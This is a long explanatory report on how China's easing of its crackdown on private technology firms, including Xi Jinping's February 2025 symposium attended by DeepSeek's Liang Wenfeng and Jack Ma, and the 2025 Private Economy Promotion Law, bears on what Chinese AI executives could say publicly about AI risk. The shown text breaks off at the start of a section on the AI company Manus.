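# DeepSeek, Xi Jinping's February 2025 meeting with private entrepreneurs, and what Chinese executives could say about AI risk

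## How did private technology founders lose official favour, and how did DeepSeek rise?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded it in 2023, and in January 2025 its low-cost models set off a fall in US technology shares. On 17 February 2025 Liang attended a symposium in Beijing where Xi Jinping, China's leader, addressed prominent private entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma of Alibaba. Many observers saw the symposium as the symbolic end of the regulatory crackdown on private technology companies that began in late 2020.

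An executive's latitude is the range of things he or she can say in public without expecting official punishment. Founders can gain economic latitude, the freedom to invest, expand and compete, without becoming freer to talk about the dangers of AI.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping human control. Fraud, lost jobs and offensive output are more ordinary concerns. Some developers run frontier-risk evaluations, which test whether a very capable model could contribute to catastrophic harm, and publish the results. One possible reason for a Chinese founder to keep quiet about such dangers is what happened to Jack Ma after an earlier round of promises.

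### The promises of 2018

Xi had held a similar meeting on 1 November 2018, when growth was slowing and private companies were struggling to borrow. Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, attended. The state news agency Xinhua published the official account, which Newsgd carried as *Xi stresses unswerving support for development of private enterprises* (2018). Ten entrepreneurs spoke, and Xi told them that private enterprises and their owners "belong to our own family". Pony Ma of Tencent and Robin Li of Baidu were in the audience, according to CCAS's *Xi Jinping Reassures Private Enterprises*.

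Xi set out six measures: lower taxes and fees, easier credit, a level playing field, better execution of policy, a "cordial and clean" relationship between officials and business, and protection of entrepreneurs' personal safety and property. On the last of these, he told investigators to respect entrepreneurs' lawful rights, to look at past irregularities "from a long-term perspective" and to favour the accused in cases of doubt (Xi 2021, *Boost the Private Sector*, the official text of part of the speech).

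None of the six measures dealt with public speech. Officials were to listen to entrepreneurs' opinions and appeals, which was a promise of access to government. In return, Xi asked entrepreneurs to look after their social image and to love the motherland, the people and the Party. He also said that any word or action that "denies, doubts or wavers over" the basic economic system went against Party policy. He was rebuking people who questioned whether China needed a private sector at all, so the statement protected private business, but it did so by declaring certain opinions unacceptable.

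### Ma's speech and the Ant share sale

Two years later Jack Ma was China's best-known entrepreneur. He had co-founded the e-commerce company Alibaba and controlled its affiliate Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and had moved into loans, investments and insurance. Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for roughly US$35 billion, the largest such sale ever attempted. On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant settled the price, Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai.

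The newsletter Interconnected published a full English translation of Ma's speech. Ma began by admitting that he had been torn about whether to speak. He then argued that the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, addressed the problems of old financial systems, whereas China's problem was that it hardly had a financial system yet. He said regulators had eliminated the risk to their own departments but left the whole economy at risk, and compared them to people who run an airport like a railway station. He also said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He wanted lending to be based on credit scores drawn from large amounts of data, which was also Ant's business. He quoted Xi twice in support.

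Senior officials at the same event had urged caution. Vice President Wang Qishan said that new financial technology had raised efficiency but also amplified risk, and Zou Jiayi, a vice finance minister, wanted the authorities to stop fintech companies from encouraging people to overspend. Two days after the speech, a reporter for the financial magazine Caixin published a rebuttal, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (Caixin, 2020). She argued that financial companies handle other people's money, so society bears the losses when they grow recklessly, and that Ant had for years acted as a bank without being subject to a bank's capital requirements. She granted that Ma had a point about the Basel rules, whose risk measures may be a poor fit for digital lenders.

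On Monday 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting, which Fortune (2020) called rare. On Tuesday, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, which also stopped the Hong Kong half of the sale. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020), Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing because the regulators had summoned its controller and top managers and the rules for financial technology were changing. The exchange did not mention the speech.

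Press accounts gave Ma's speech a much larger role in the halting of Ant's share sale. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale. Reuters (2020), relaying that story, added from its own reporting that the general office of the State Council, China's cabinet, had compiled a report on public reaction to the speech and sent it to senior leaders, including Xi. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* summarises a later Journal report that offered another motive: a government investigation had found well-connected investors behind Ant's shareholders, including a firm where a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin was a partner.

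These explanations can all be true. The timing strongly suggests that the speech mattered, but there was a case for regulating Ant regardless, and a 2018 reorganisation of the ministries had already concentrated power over antitrust and data in fewer bodies. The claim about Xi's personal role relies on anonymous officials.

Ma largely disappeared from public view. About a year after the speech, City A.M.'s *China tech crackdown* reported that he no longer posted on social media and was rarely seen in public. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant. He promoted AI in a speech for Ant's twentieth anniversary in December 2024, as Chen (2024) reported in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, therefore slightly overstated his absence when it wrote that he had been out of public view from November 2020 until the symposium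 where Xi received him.

### The crackdown spreads, then eases

Within weeks the campaign had gone well beyond Ant. Later in November 2020 the authorities summoned 27 internet companies and lectured them on monopoly, unfair competition and counterfeit goods, according to Zhang, in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*. (Zhang's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.) In December a government meeting adopted the slogan that came to stand for the whole effort, a fight against the "disorderly expansion of capital". The main measures against other companies were these:

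- In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba about US$2.8 billion, a record, for monopolistic conduct and ordered it to change how it did business.
- Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The cyberspace regulator opened a data-security investigation and had Didi's app taken out of the app stores. A year later it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion), and two executives 1 million yuan each, as the South China Morning Post reported.
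- The education ministry went after private tutoring companies, and the games regulator approved no new titles for nine months. MERICS's *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, from a German institute that studies China, counted these two sectors among the hardest hit and noted layoffs in both.
- Financial regulators put the lending and payment arms of 13 more companies, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance among them, through the same kind of overhaul as Ant.

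Prominent companies lost more than US$1 trillion in market value. Scholars disagree about why the state acted. Some point to the real harms of unchecked platforms. Others point to the Party's wish to reassert control over rich and popular businesses, Xi's drive against inequality, or rivalry with the United States, which made semiconductors look more useful to the state than shopping apps.

The government began easing the crackdown in 2022, when the economy was weak, and Reuters's *China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) lists the steps. In March Vice-Premier Liu He called for market-friendly policies. In April the games regulator resumed issuing licences, and the Politburo, in a meeting chaired by Xi, promised support for internet platforms. In May Liu told a meeting that included Baidu's founder that the government backed technology companies and their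 share listings. The Didi fine in July closed the investigation into the company.

In January 2023, Guo Shuqing, the central bank's Party secretary, said the overhaul of the platforms' financial businesses was "basically" over and that he now wanted the same companies to lead growth and create jobs (He, CNN, *China's crackdown on tech giants is 'basically' over, top official says*). Regulators closed the overhaul in July 2023 with fines of 7.123 billion yuan for Ant and nearly 3 billion for Tencent's payment company. *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) quoted the securities regulator as saying that work had shifted to "normalised supervision". Alibaba's shares rose on the news of Ant's fine.

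Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, reported that analysts called the February 2025 symposium a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, even though officials had stopped the regulatory blitz years before. Founders had regained much of the economic latitude they got back in 2022 and 2023. If that alone had been enough to make them speak more openly about the dangers of AI, the change should have been visible well before the symposium.

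### What an executive could learn from it

Taken literally, the Ant affair was a lesson about finance. In his speech, Ma attacked financial regulators and state-dominated banks while his own financial company was waiting for regulatory approval. He did not mention AI. The authorities' stated grounds for the later cases were monopoly, data handling, capital rules and the cost of schooling, not anything an executive had said about technology.

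Ma complained that officials worried too much about risk. A founder who warns of catastrophic risk from AI is, if anything, complaining that people worry too little, which is closer to Wang Qishan's position at the Bund Summit than to Ma's. On this narrow reading, a Chinese executive in 2021 had no particular reason to think that talking about AI danger would bring trouble.

Cautious people seem at least as likely to have drawn a broader lesson. Ma's fame and wealth did not protect him, nor did quoting Xi approvingly and presenting his views as those of a retired amateur. The exchange had cited only financial rules, so nobody outside the leadership could tell which of his words had got him into trouble, or whether they had mattered more than the shareholders. An executive who doesn't know which remarks are unacceptable will probably avoid anything close to them, on AI as well as banking.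 A warning about AI can also amount to criticism of the state, for instance if it implies that the government is promoting a technology it does not know how to control.

Neither reading reveals much about what executives told officials in private. At the 2018 meeting, ten entrepreneurs offered suggestions to Xi in person. Ma made his criticism in a public speech, and the transcript and video were online within days. A founder worried about AI could have spoken to officials in person and left no public trace, so public silence is weak evidence of what a founder thinks.

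All of this is inference about how executives read the affair. The fines, the dates and Ma's long retreat are on record.

### A hedge fund builds a language model

Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023, the month of the final Ant fine, so the company did not exist during the crackdown. He was in business throughout that period, but in a part of finance that drew far less attention than Ant.

Liang was born in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong province and studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. According to Geopolitechs, in *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*, he began quantitative trading, in which mathematical models pick the trades, in 2008 and founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015. The fund introduced its first AI-driven strategies in 2016, ran entirely on AI by 2017 and managed more than 100 billion yuan at its peak. DeepSeek grew out of that business. Its declared goal was artificial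 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in every area. A Reuters profile on Fidelity's site, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, noted that the company deliberately avoided building consumer apps and had its staff work on the models.

V2, released in May 2024, was the first DeepSeek model to attract attention, because it was so cheap to use. The Hangzhou government, in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), claimed that V2 had cut the cost of inference (running a finished model to answer questions) "by over 70 times compared to competitors". The city was praising a local company and did not name the competitors, but V2 started a price war among Chinese developers.

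Two design choices account for much of the saving. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into many blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. A very large model therefore needs only about as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. Multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek developed, compresses the record a model keeps of the text so far. That record would otherwise fill a chip's memory in long exchanges.

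DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before answering. On several benchmarks it performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the US company OpenAI had released in full only the month before.

Much of the excitement was about cost, and the figures need care:

- The US$5.5 million that DeepSeek had disclosed by then refers to the training of V3. Geopolitechs called it "merely the tip of the iceberg", because larger successors would need far more computing power and the company was already short of chips.
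- The often-quoted US$294,000 is for the training of R1, which started from the finished V3. It leaves out what V3 itself had cost.

Neither sum is the price of the whole programme, with its staff, its hardware and its failed experiments.

Investors still reacted to the headline. DeepSeek released a free AI assistant that same month, and technology shares fell around the world in the last week of January, with a massive selloff in the United States. According to Gordon, R1 and its related models appeared to match American products on a much smaller budget, which cast doubt on the idea that the future of AI lay in expensive proprietary systems. By mid-February the carmaker BYD was building DeepSeek's model into its products, and Baidu and Tencent were offering it to customers even though they had models of their own.

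### Open weights

Other companies could adopt R1 so fast because DeepSeek gives its models away. It publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. The more exact term for such models is open weights, though news reports usually call them open source. OpenAI, by contrast, kept o1 on its own servers and sold access to it.

Whether a company releases a model's weights directly affects catastrophic risk. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, none of these measures work on copies that other people hold, and a user with modest skills can retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. But open weights also let outside researchers examine a model far more closely than a closed one, and they prevent any single company from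 controlling who may use it. A developer like DeepSeek therefore has to make its safety decision before release, because it cannot undo a mistake it discovers afterwards.

### The premier's roundtable

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang was in Beijing for a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, heard suggestions on the draft Government Work Report, the annual statement of economic policy. Some later accounts make it sound like a private meeting. Xinhua's English report, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), gave the date and purpose but did not name Liang. The Chinese readout from the state broadcaster CCTV named him as one of nine speakers. The others were two bankers, a university's Party secretary, two robotics experts, the deputy directors of a hospital and of the National Library, and a champion gymnast. Liang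 was the only speaker from a company that makes large language models. The head of MiniMax, the second AI company to get a seat, spoke at the January 2026 round, as Yicai Global noted in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

Liang's remarks to the premier are not public. The Hangzhou government wrote only that he shared his insights into the AI industry. The two readouts summarise the speakers collectively, saying that they praised the past year's achievements and offered suggestions, and mostly cover Li's views on fiscal policy, reform and growth. Neither mentions Liang raising any danger of AI, but such general summaries would not show it if he had.

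DeepSeek had drawn official attention before the American panic, since the invitation to the roundtable must have gone out before R1 was public and before US shares fell. ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* took the roundtable as a sign that policymakers at the highest level had now noticed DeepSeek. Their interest can only have come from V2, V3 and the company's reputation in the industry.

A national champion is a company that the state treats as carrying the country's technological ambitions, whoever owns it. In February 2025 Gordon still reserved the label for established companies such as Huawei and BYD, and listed DeepSeek among the "up-and-comers". Liang did little to seek that status. In the month after R1's release he gave no interviews and made no public comments, as The Star reported in *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, and his company turned away visitors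 and would-be investors.

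## What did the February 2025 symposium promise founders?

The symposium took place on the morning of 17 February 2025, four weeks after Liang had spoken at the premier's roundtable. Around midday the state news agency Xinhua published a three-sentence notice, *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), which named four leaders and no entrepreneurs. The readout, the official account of the meeting, was much longer. Its English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), names the six entrepreneurs who spoke. Ma and Liang are not among them, and the public learned of their attendance from television pictures.

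### The people in the room

Wang Huning, who chairs China's top political advisory body, presided. Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended, so three members of the Politburo Standing Committee joined Xi, the same number as in 2018. The other officials included He Lifeng, the vice premier for the economy; Shi Taifeng, whose department managed the Party's relations with private business; and Li Shulei, the head of propaganda.

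The six speakers were Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope, Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree and Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. According to the readout, they offered insights and suggestions on developing the private sector. The readout contains no summary of their speeches and no account of how the organisers chose them. AI matters to several of these companies, since Huawei designs AI chips and Unitree builds humanoid robots, but none of the six companies is known mainly for language models.

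Observers had to study the footage to identify the rest of the guests. Gordon reported that Chinese commentators drew seating charts to work out which companies the leadership favoured most. Guo (2025) picked out Jack Ma, Pony Ma of Tencent and Liang in *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN. Guo described DeepSeek as a specialist in data analysis and search and got the name of its model wrong, so parts of the state media apparently still knew little about the company.

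Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places Jack Ma in the front row with Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL, Leng Youbin of the dairy company Feihe, Nan Cunhui of the electrical group Chint and Qi Xiangdong of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin. It also names Pony Ma and Liang, but its wording leaves unclear where they sat. A list in CCTV News' *正泰集团、宁德时代、比亚迪董事长出席民营企业座谈会* (2025), labelled incomplete, has eleven names: the six speakers and the same five front-row guests. Liang and Pony Ma are not on it, so they may have sat further back, but that is a guess.

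In a same-day report carried by Fortune, Bloomberg wrote that Xi listened to representatives of private firms "including" Jack Ma, which suggests that Ma addressed him. The readout does not support this. Ma sat in the audience, and his attendance marked his return to official favour, which he had lost after a speech.

RIETI counted 31 invited entrepreneurs, five of them born after 1980. Five of the six speakers ran what RIETI calls "hard tech" companies, in fields such as chips, batteries and robots. Food producers and a cybersecurity company also attended, which RIETI attributed to the government's concern with national security. No property developer attended. Five of the companies were based in Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

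The most conspicuous absentee was Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, which develops its own large language models. He had been in the audience in 2018. Two sources told Reuters there was no sign of him, according to Nukta's *Baidu share slide wipes $2.4 billion off market value*, and Caixin Global's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector's Role in Rare Meeting With Business Titans* (2025) also recorded his absence. Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 7 percent lower. Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* reported that Richard Liu of the online retailer JD.com was also missing and that his company's shares fell more than 3 percent.

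Outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers left Li out or he stayed away for some other reason. Investors reacted without knowing which, and their reaction showed how much official favour was worth. A founder who had just regained it could see how much they might lose by making a careless remark.

### Xi's promises and his requests

Xi began with continuity. The Party's basic policies on private business, he said, "cannot and will not be changed". He acknowledged that companies faced difficulties but called them local, temporary and solvable. He then made commitments in four areas:

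- **Market access.** Officials must remove barriers that keep private companies from competing fairly or from getting land, capital and other inputs on equal terms. The state would go on opening the competitive parts of infrastructure to all companies.
- **Finance.** The government would work harder on the difficulty and high cost of borrowing.
- **Late payments.** It would deal with overdue bills owed to private companies.
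- **Legal protection.** It would act against arbitrary charges, fines, inspections and seizures, and protect the lawful rights of companies and their owners.

Much of this repeated the promises of 2018, although the tax cuts that headed the earlier list do not appear in the 2025 readout. By making the same promises again after more than six years, Xi implicitly conceded that officials had not fully delivered them.

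In return, Xi asked entrepreneurs to love their country, stick to their core business, innovate, and contribute to national projects from rural development to modern industry. He also asked them to run their companies better, treat workers well, protect the environment and give what they could to charity. He warned that no company, whoever owned it, would escape investigation for illegal acts. Regulators kept all the legal tools they had used in the crackdown.

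### AI and public speech in the readout

The readout does not mention artificial intelligence, and neither does the Chinese wording of Xi's remarks in the bilingual text of Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025). The nearest phrases are "technological innovation" and "new quality productive forces", a Party term for growth driven by advanced technology. Data appears once, in a list of resources that companies should manage better. RIETI read Liang's attendance as proof that the government had put AI at the core of national strategy. That may be correct about policy, but it rests on the guest list and has no direct support in the readout.

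Safety is missing too. The word "risk" appears once, where Xi tells companies to improve their "risk prevention mechanisms". The same sentence deals with shareholders and internal supervision, so he meant ordinary business risks.

In the published account, Xi did not promise entrepreneurs any freedom to speak in public. The closest passages point towards conformity. He called for people to "unify thinking" and to align their thoughts and actions with the leadership's assessment of conditions at home and abroad, and he said entrepreneurs should hold "correct values". In context he was mainly asking for confidence in the economy, and reading these lines as a ban on discussing AI would be a stretch. Still, they offered no encouragement to a founder who privately thought that a national priority was dangerous.

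The readout is only a summary of the speech. In August 2025 the Party journal Qiushi published a fuller version as an article by Xi, which CGTN's *President Xi's article on promoting healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) had announced the day before. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translated the article and described it as the "main part" of the speech, much longer than the readout. The official summary printed by China Information News (2025) opens with the same assurances and adds that the constitution and the Party charter both embody them. Because even the Qiushi text is incomplete, the absence of AI from the readout does not prove that nobody raised it at the meeting. But an executive deciding in February what was safe to say had only the readout to go by, unless he had attended.

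### The promises become law

On the afternoon of the symposium, according to Geopolitechs, the leaders of China's legislature proposed putting a draft law on the private sector on the following week's agenda. Work on the law began before the symposium. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) lists a public consultation in October 2024 and a first reading that December. Legislators adopted the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025) called it the country's first fundamental law devoted to the sector.

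The statute, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法* (2025), has 78 articles, and each of Xi's four commitments has a counterpart in it:

| Commitment at the symposium | Main provisions of the law |
|---|---|
| Market access | Private companies may enter any field outside a national list of restricted sectors (Article 10). Officials must review new measures for harm to fair competition (Article 11). |
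| Finance | Banks must treat private borrowers equally, and a bank that breaks an agreement by calling in a loan early is liable for it (Article 24). |
| Late payments | State bodies may not put off paying because of staff changes or internal procedures (Article 67). |
| Legal protection | No body may impose a fine that has no legal basis (Article 61). Investigators must distinguish business disputes from crimes (Article 63). |

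How much the law adds is in dispute. Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law at Yale, found little new in its substance. In *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025), she writes that it mostly restates duties that officials already had and often ignored. The second draft reportedly required the central and local governments to report regularly to legislatures on what they had done for private business, but the final version dropped that clause without explanation. Companies can sue, but they seldom want to because they have to keep dealing with the same regulators.

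Horsley also pointed out that the law compensates a company when the government breaks a specific commitment to it, but not when a general policy change destroys its business, as happened to the tutoring companies in 2021. Article 45 does require officials to pay attention to companies' views when they draft rules that closely affect business, and to leave a transition period where necessary. Ant could have cited such a clause in 2020, but it could not have forced the regulators to wait.

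Xu (2025), in *A Great Leap Forward*, views the law more favourably, as a structural reform that embeds the private economy in the constitutional order. Fixed rules are worth more to a company than a leader's assurances. But Horsley's doubts seem to matter more for a founder who fears another national campaign, because the crackdown came from the top of the system and the law's penalties fall mainly on individual officials who break rules on competition, seizures or payment.

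### Articles that bear on what entrepreneurs may say

The law does not give entrepreneurs a right to speak in public. It also does not forbid them to discuss AI, a term it never uses, but several of its provisions affect speech.

Article 5 requires private companies and the people who run them to support the leadership of the Communist Party. It also commits the state to stronger "ideological and political guidance" of entrepreneurs. Article 7 gives part of that work to the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business, and Article 34 confirms the political role of Party branches inside companies. Horsley, commenting on the draft in *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (Brookings, 2025), read such clauses as signs of the Party's lasting unease about private business. The clauses set a general expectation of loyalty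 but don't list forbidden subjects.

Article 43 more specifically requires entrepreneurs who invest or operate abroad to "safeguard the national image" and not to harm national security or national interests. The law does not define the national image. If a Chinese AI founder with overseas operations told a foreign audience that Chinese models were dangerous, a hostile official could cite Article 43 against him. However, the clause concerns conduct in overseas business, and its drafters probably did not have such statements in mind.

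Other articles give companies official channels for raising concerns. Governments must set up ways for companies to communicate with them and must solve the reasonable problems that companies report (Article 44). Trade associations must pass on their industry's demands (Article 56). Article 30 guarantees private companies a part in setting technical standards, so an AI developer could argue for, say, a test that models must pass before release. Companies can use all of these channels to reach officials or committees without telling the public anything.

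The strongest speech provision, Article 59, restricts what people can say about companies. It bans using the internet to maliciously damage the reputation of a company or its owner through insult or defamation. Online platforms must deal with such material and report it to the authorities. Victims can ask a court to order the offender to stop and claim damages for business losses.

On the day of the symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six cases on corporate reputation and called for severe punishment of people who maliciously spread false information that disrupts a company's business, as China Daily's *Top court steps up protection of firms' reputation rights* (2025) reported. On the law's first anniversary, the court and the main economic planning agency renewed their commitment to private business. China Daily's *Firms' lawful rights upheld* (2026) illustrated the pledge with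 a case against a micro-blogger who had harmed a company's reputation online.

Smear campaigns against Chinese entrepreneurs are a problem, and Article 59, as written, does not apply to honest criticism. But a blogger or independent researcher who wants to call a popular company's model unsafe now has to consider how a court would treat an error. The rehabilitation of private business may therefore have made some people more careful about discussing a company's risks, even as the company gained room to grow.

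### How observers read the signal

Observers who saw a real change in policy could cite Xi's personal involvement. You Chuanman, a law lecturer in Singapore, told Bloomberg that it was the "strongest signal" China could send to restore confidence. RIETI saw Ma's presence as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation to support. In Guo's article, Li Yong of the think tank D&C saw the meeting as rejecting the idea that private business should gradually withdraw from the economy.

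You himself was careful about the size of the change. He called it an "enabling policy" and denied that it was a 180-degree shift, since the official tone had been softening for some time. This fits the view that the symposium was a symbolic end to a campaign already over. On that view the interesting question is why Xi chose to make the gesture in February 2025, and there were several plausible reasons:

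- Washington had just put a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods. Larry Hu, chief China economist at the bank Macquarie, thought that Beijing was becoming more pro-business because a second trade war was coming, as Gordon reported.
- Confidence among private companies was still weak. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* argued that Xi hoped to build on a run of good news from the sector.
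- DeepSeek was a large part of that good news. Goldman Sachs credited R1 and other new Chinese models with helping to start a rally in Chinese shares.

If these explanations are right, DeepSeek was useful to the government as evidence of success. That gave Liang some protection, but also a reason not to detract from that success by dwelling on how people might misuse his models.

Others would say the symposium offered companies support on the condition that they serve national goals. The best evidence for this is in the Brookings commentary, which cites a Party guideline that calls private businesspeople "our own people" but also treats them as a source of risk because their values and interests differ. The guest list, which included chipmakers and robot builders but no property developers, also supports this reading, as does Xi's habit of pairing each assurance with a duty.

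An earlier meeting shows how little protection such occasions can give. On 21 July 2020 Xi chaired a symposium for entrepreneurs, which Geopolitechs describes as an effort to restore confidence during the pandemic. It was broader than the 2018 and 2025 meetings, as it included state-owned and foreign companies, and *Xi stresses support for private sector* (Mo, 2025) does not count it as the last meeting of this kind. Xi praised the entrepreneurial spirit and stressed that the economy needed its companies to survive. Three months later Ma gave his speech in Shanghai, and the crackdown began.

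The conditional bargain explains more than the other two accounts because it explains both the generous tone and the list of duties, and it is compatible with the crackdown having ended earlier. A real turn would have required the leadership to accept limits on its power to change course, and neither the readout nor the law contains any that a company could enforce. The bargain is still an interpretation, since nobody has published an agreement in those terms and governments elsewhere also favour companies that serve their plans.

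### Why room to invest need not bring room to speak

When a founder invests, the state directly gains jobs, tax revenue and technology that it might otherwise have to import. It gains much less, and may lose something, when the same founder tells the public that the technology could get out of control. A government can therefore relax its control over business and keep its control over speech without contradicting itself.

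The remedies differ as well. A company that receives an unlawful fine can cite Article 61 and appeal under Article 65. If an official phones a founder and advises him to avoid a subject, there may be no document to appeal against, and the law doesn't specify which subjects are safe. Greater success can make him more cautious, because he has more to lose. Liang had a small public profile when DeepSeek released V2, but by February 2025 his company's reputation was moving stock markets and he had appeared on state television.

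Economic latitude could still widen speech, most simply by reducing fear. Executives who had concluded from Ma's fall that any controversial remark could ruin them now saw him a few metres from Xi. They might reasonably have judged speaking to be less dangerous than before, even though nobody had promised them anything about speech. But Ma was silent at the meeting, so his presence showed that a man could be forgiven for an old speech without showing how officials would receive a new one.

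A founder could take a slower route by raising catastrophic risk privately with a ministry or a standards committee. If officials then took up the subject, he could discuss it in public by repeating the official position, but he would still find it hard to say that the government was doing too little.

Commercial growth may bring outside pressure to disclose risks. Foreign customers and regulators often want to know how a developer tests its models, and a company that sells shares normally has to describe its main business risks to investors. Easier access to markets and finance makes such demands more likely, and a company can meet them in technical documents without its founder giving a speech. In February 2025 DeepSeek faced little of this pressure because it had no listed shares, wanted no outside investors and gave its models away.

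## Which controls on founders and AI researchers remained?

Within two weeks of the symposium, journalists reported restrictions on some of the people the leadership had just honoured. Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources, so the restrictions are less certain than the fines and laws of earlier years.

### Interviews

Only one of the reported controls directly concerned speech. Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, according to a Reuters article that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025) published on 27 February. Reuters attributed this to one person "familiar with Chinese official thinking" and did not date the instruction, so officials may have issued it before Liang met Xi.

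If the account is right, DeepSeek needed clearance for an interview on any subject, from its prices to catastrophic risk, so officials could have blocked interviews about a topic without formally banning it. But the reported instruction applied only to the media, and DeepSeek would still have been free to publish safety results in its technical papers, as other developers often do.

Liang's silence began before the instruction. He last spoke to any media outlet in July 2024, half a year before R1 made him famous, and a former employer described him as "low-key and introverted".

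### Travel advice and passports in early 2025

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the Taipei Times summary (2025), officials feared that experts would divulge confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the US might have executives detained and use them as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done when Canada held a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

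This was advice, at least formally. GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no official ban, only warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai. People who did travel had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. That requirement affects speech more directly than the advice does, because a researcher who had discussed the dangers of AI with American colleagues might have to describe the conversation to an official.

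The reports about passports concerned only DeepSeek. On 14 March, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that its executives had in recent weeks barred some of the staff who develop its models from travelling abroad freely. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relayed from the same report that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key employees.

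NDTV linked the passport rule to tighter government regulation, whereas The Information's account began with the company's executives. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the government or the company was behind the rule, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. A company with a small team and rich competitors has its own reasons to stop researchers from leaving. The passport story is therefore weaker evidence of state control than its many retellings suggest.

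### Approval for foreign trips in 2026

Bloomberg reported stricter controls on 26 May 2026. Its article *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said government agencies had begun requiring individuals doing advanced AI work of strategic importance to get official approval before any trip abroad. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Reuters repeated the story the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

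The travel restrictions covered startup founders, researchers and executives, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Officials chose people mainly for the importance of their work, so the list could include a junior engineer and omit a senior manager. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people were on it. Neither company answered Information Age's questions.

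TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) explained that China has long controlled the travel of key staff at state-owned companies, but that such controls are far less common at private ones. On travel, the state was treating private AI developers more like its own companies. The change of status that brought Liang to the meeting with Xi may also have led to travel restrictions on some of his staff.

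In early 2025, the reported controls consisted of advice about travel to the United States. If Bloomberg's sources were right, approval became compulsory for all foreign travel fifteen months after the symposium, which is hard to reconcile with a general loosening.

China issued new regulations on outbound investment on 1 June 2026, and they took effect on 1 July. They restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The regulations cover the movement of technology and skilled people out of China, and their wording on staff does not address opinions.

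### The Manus founders

The case of Manus, another AI company, shows how far such controls could go. Manus makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). It began in China and moved to Singapore, and the US company Meta bought it in 2025 for about US$2 billion.

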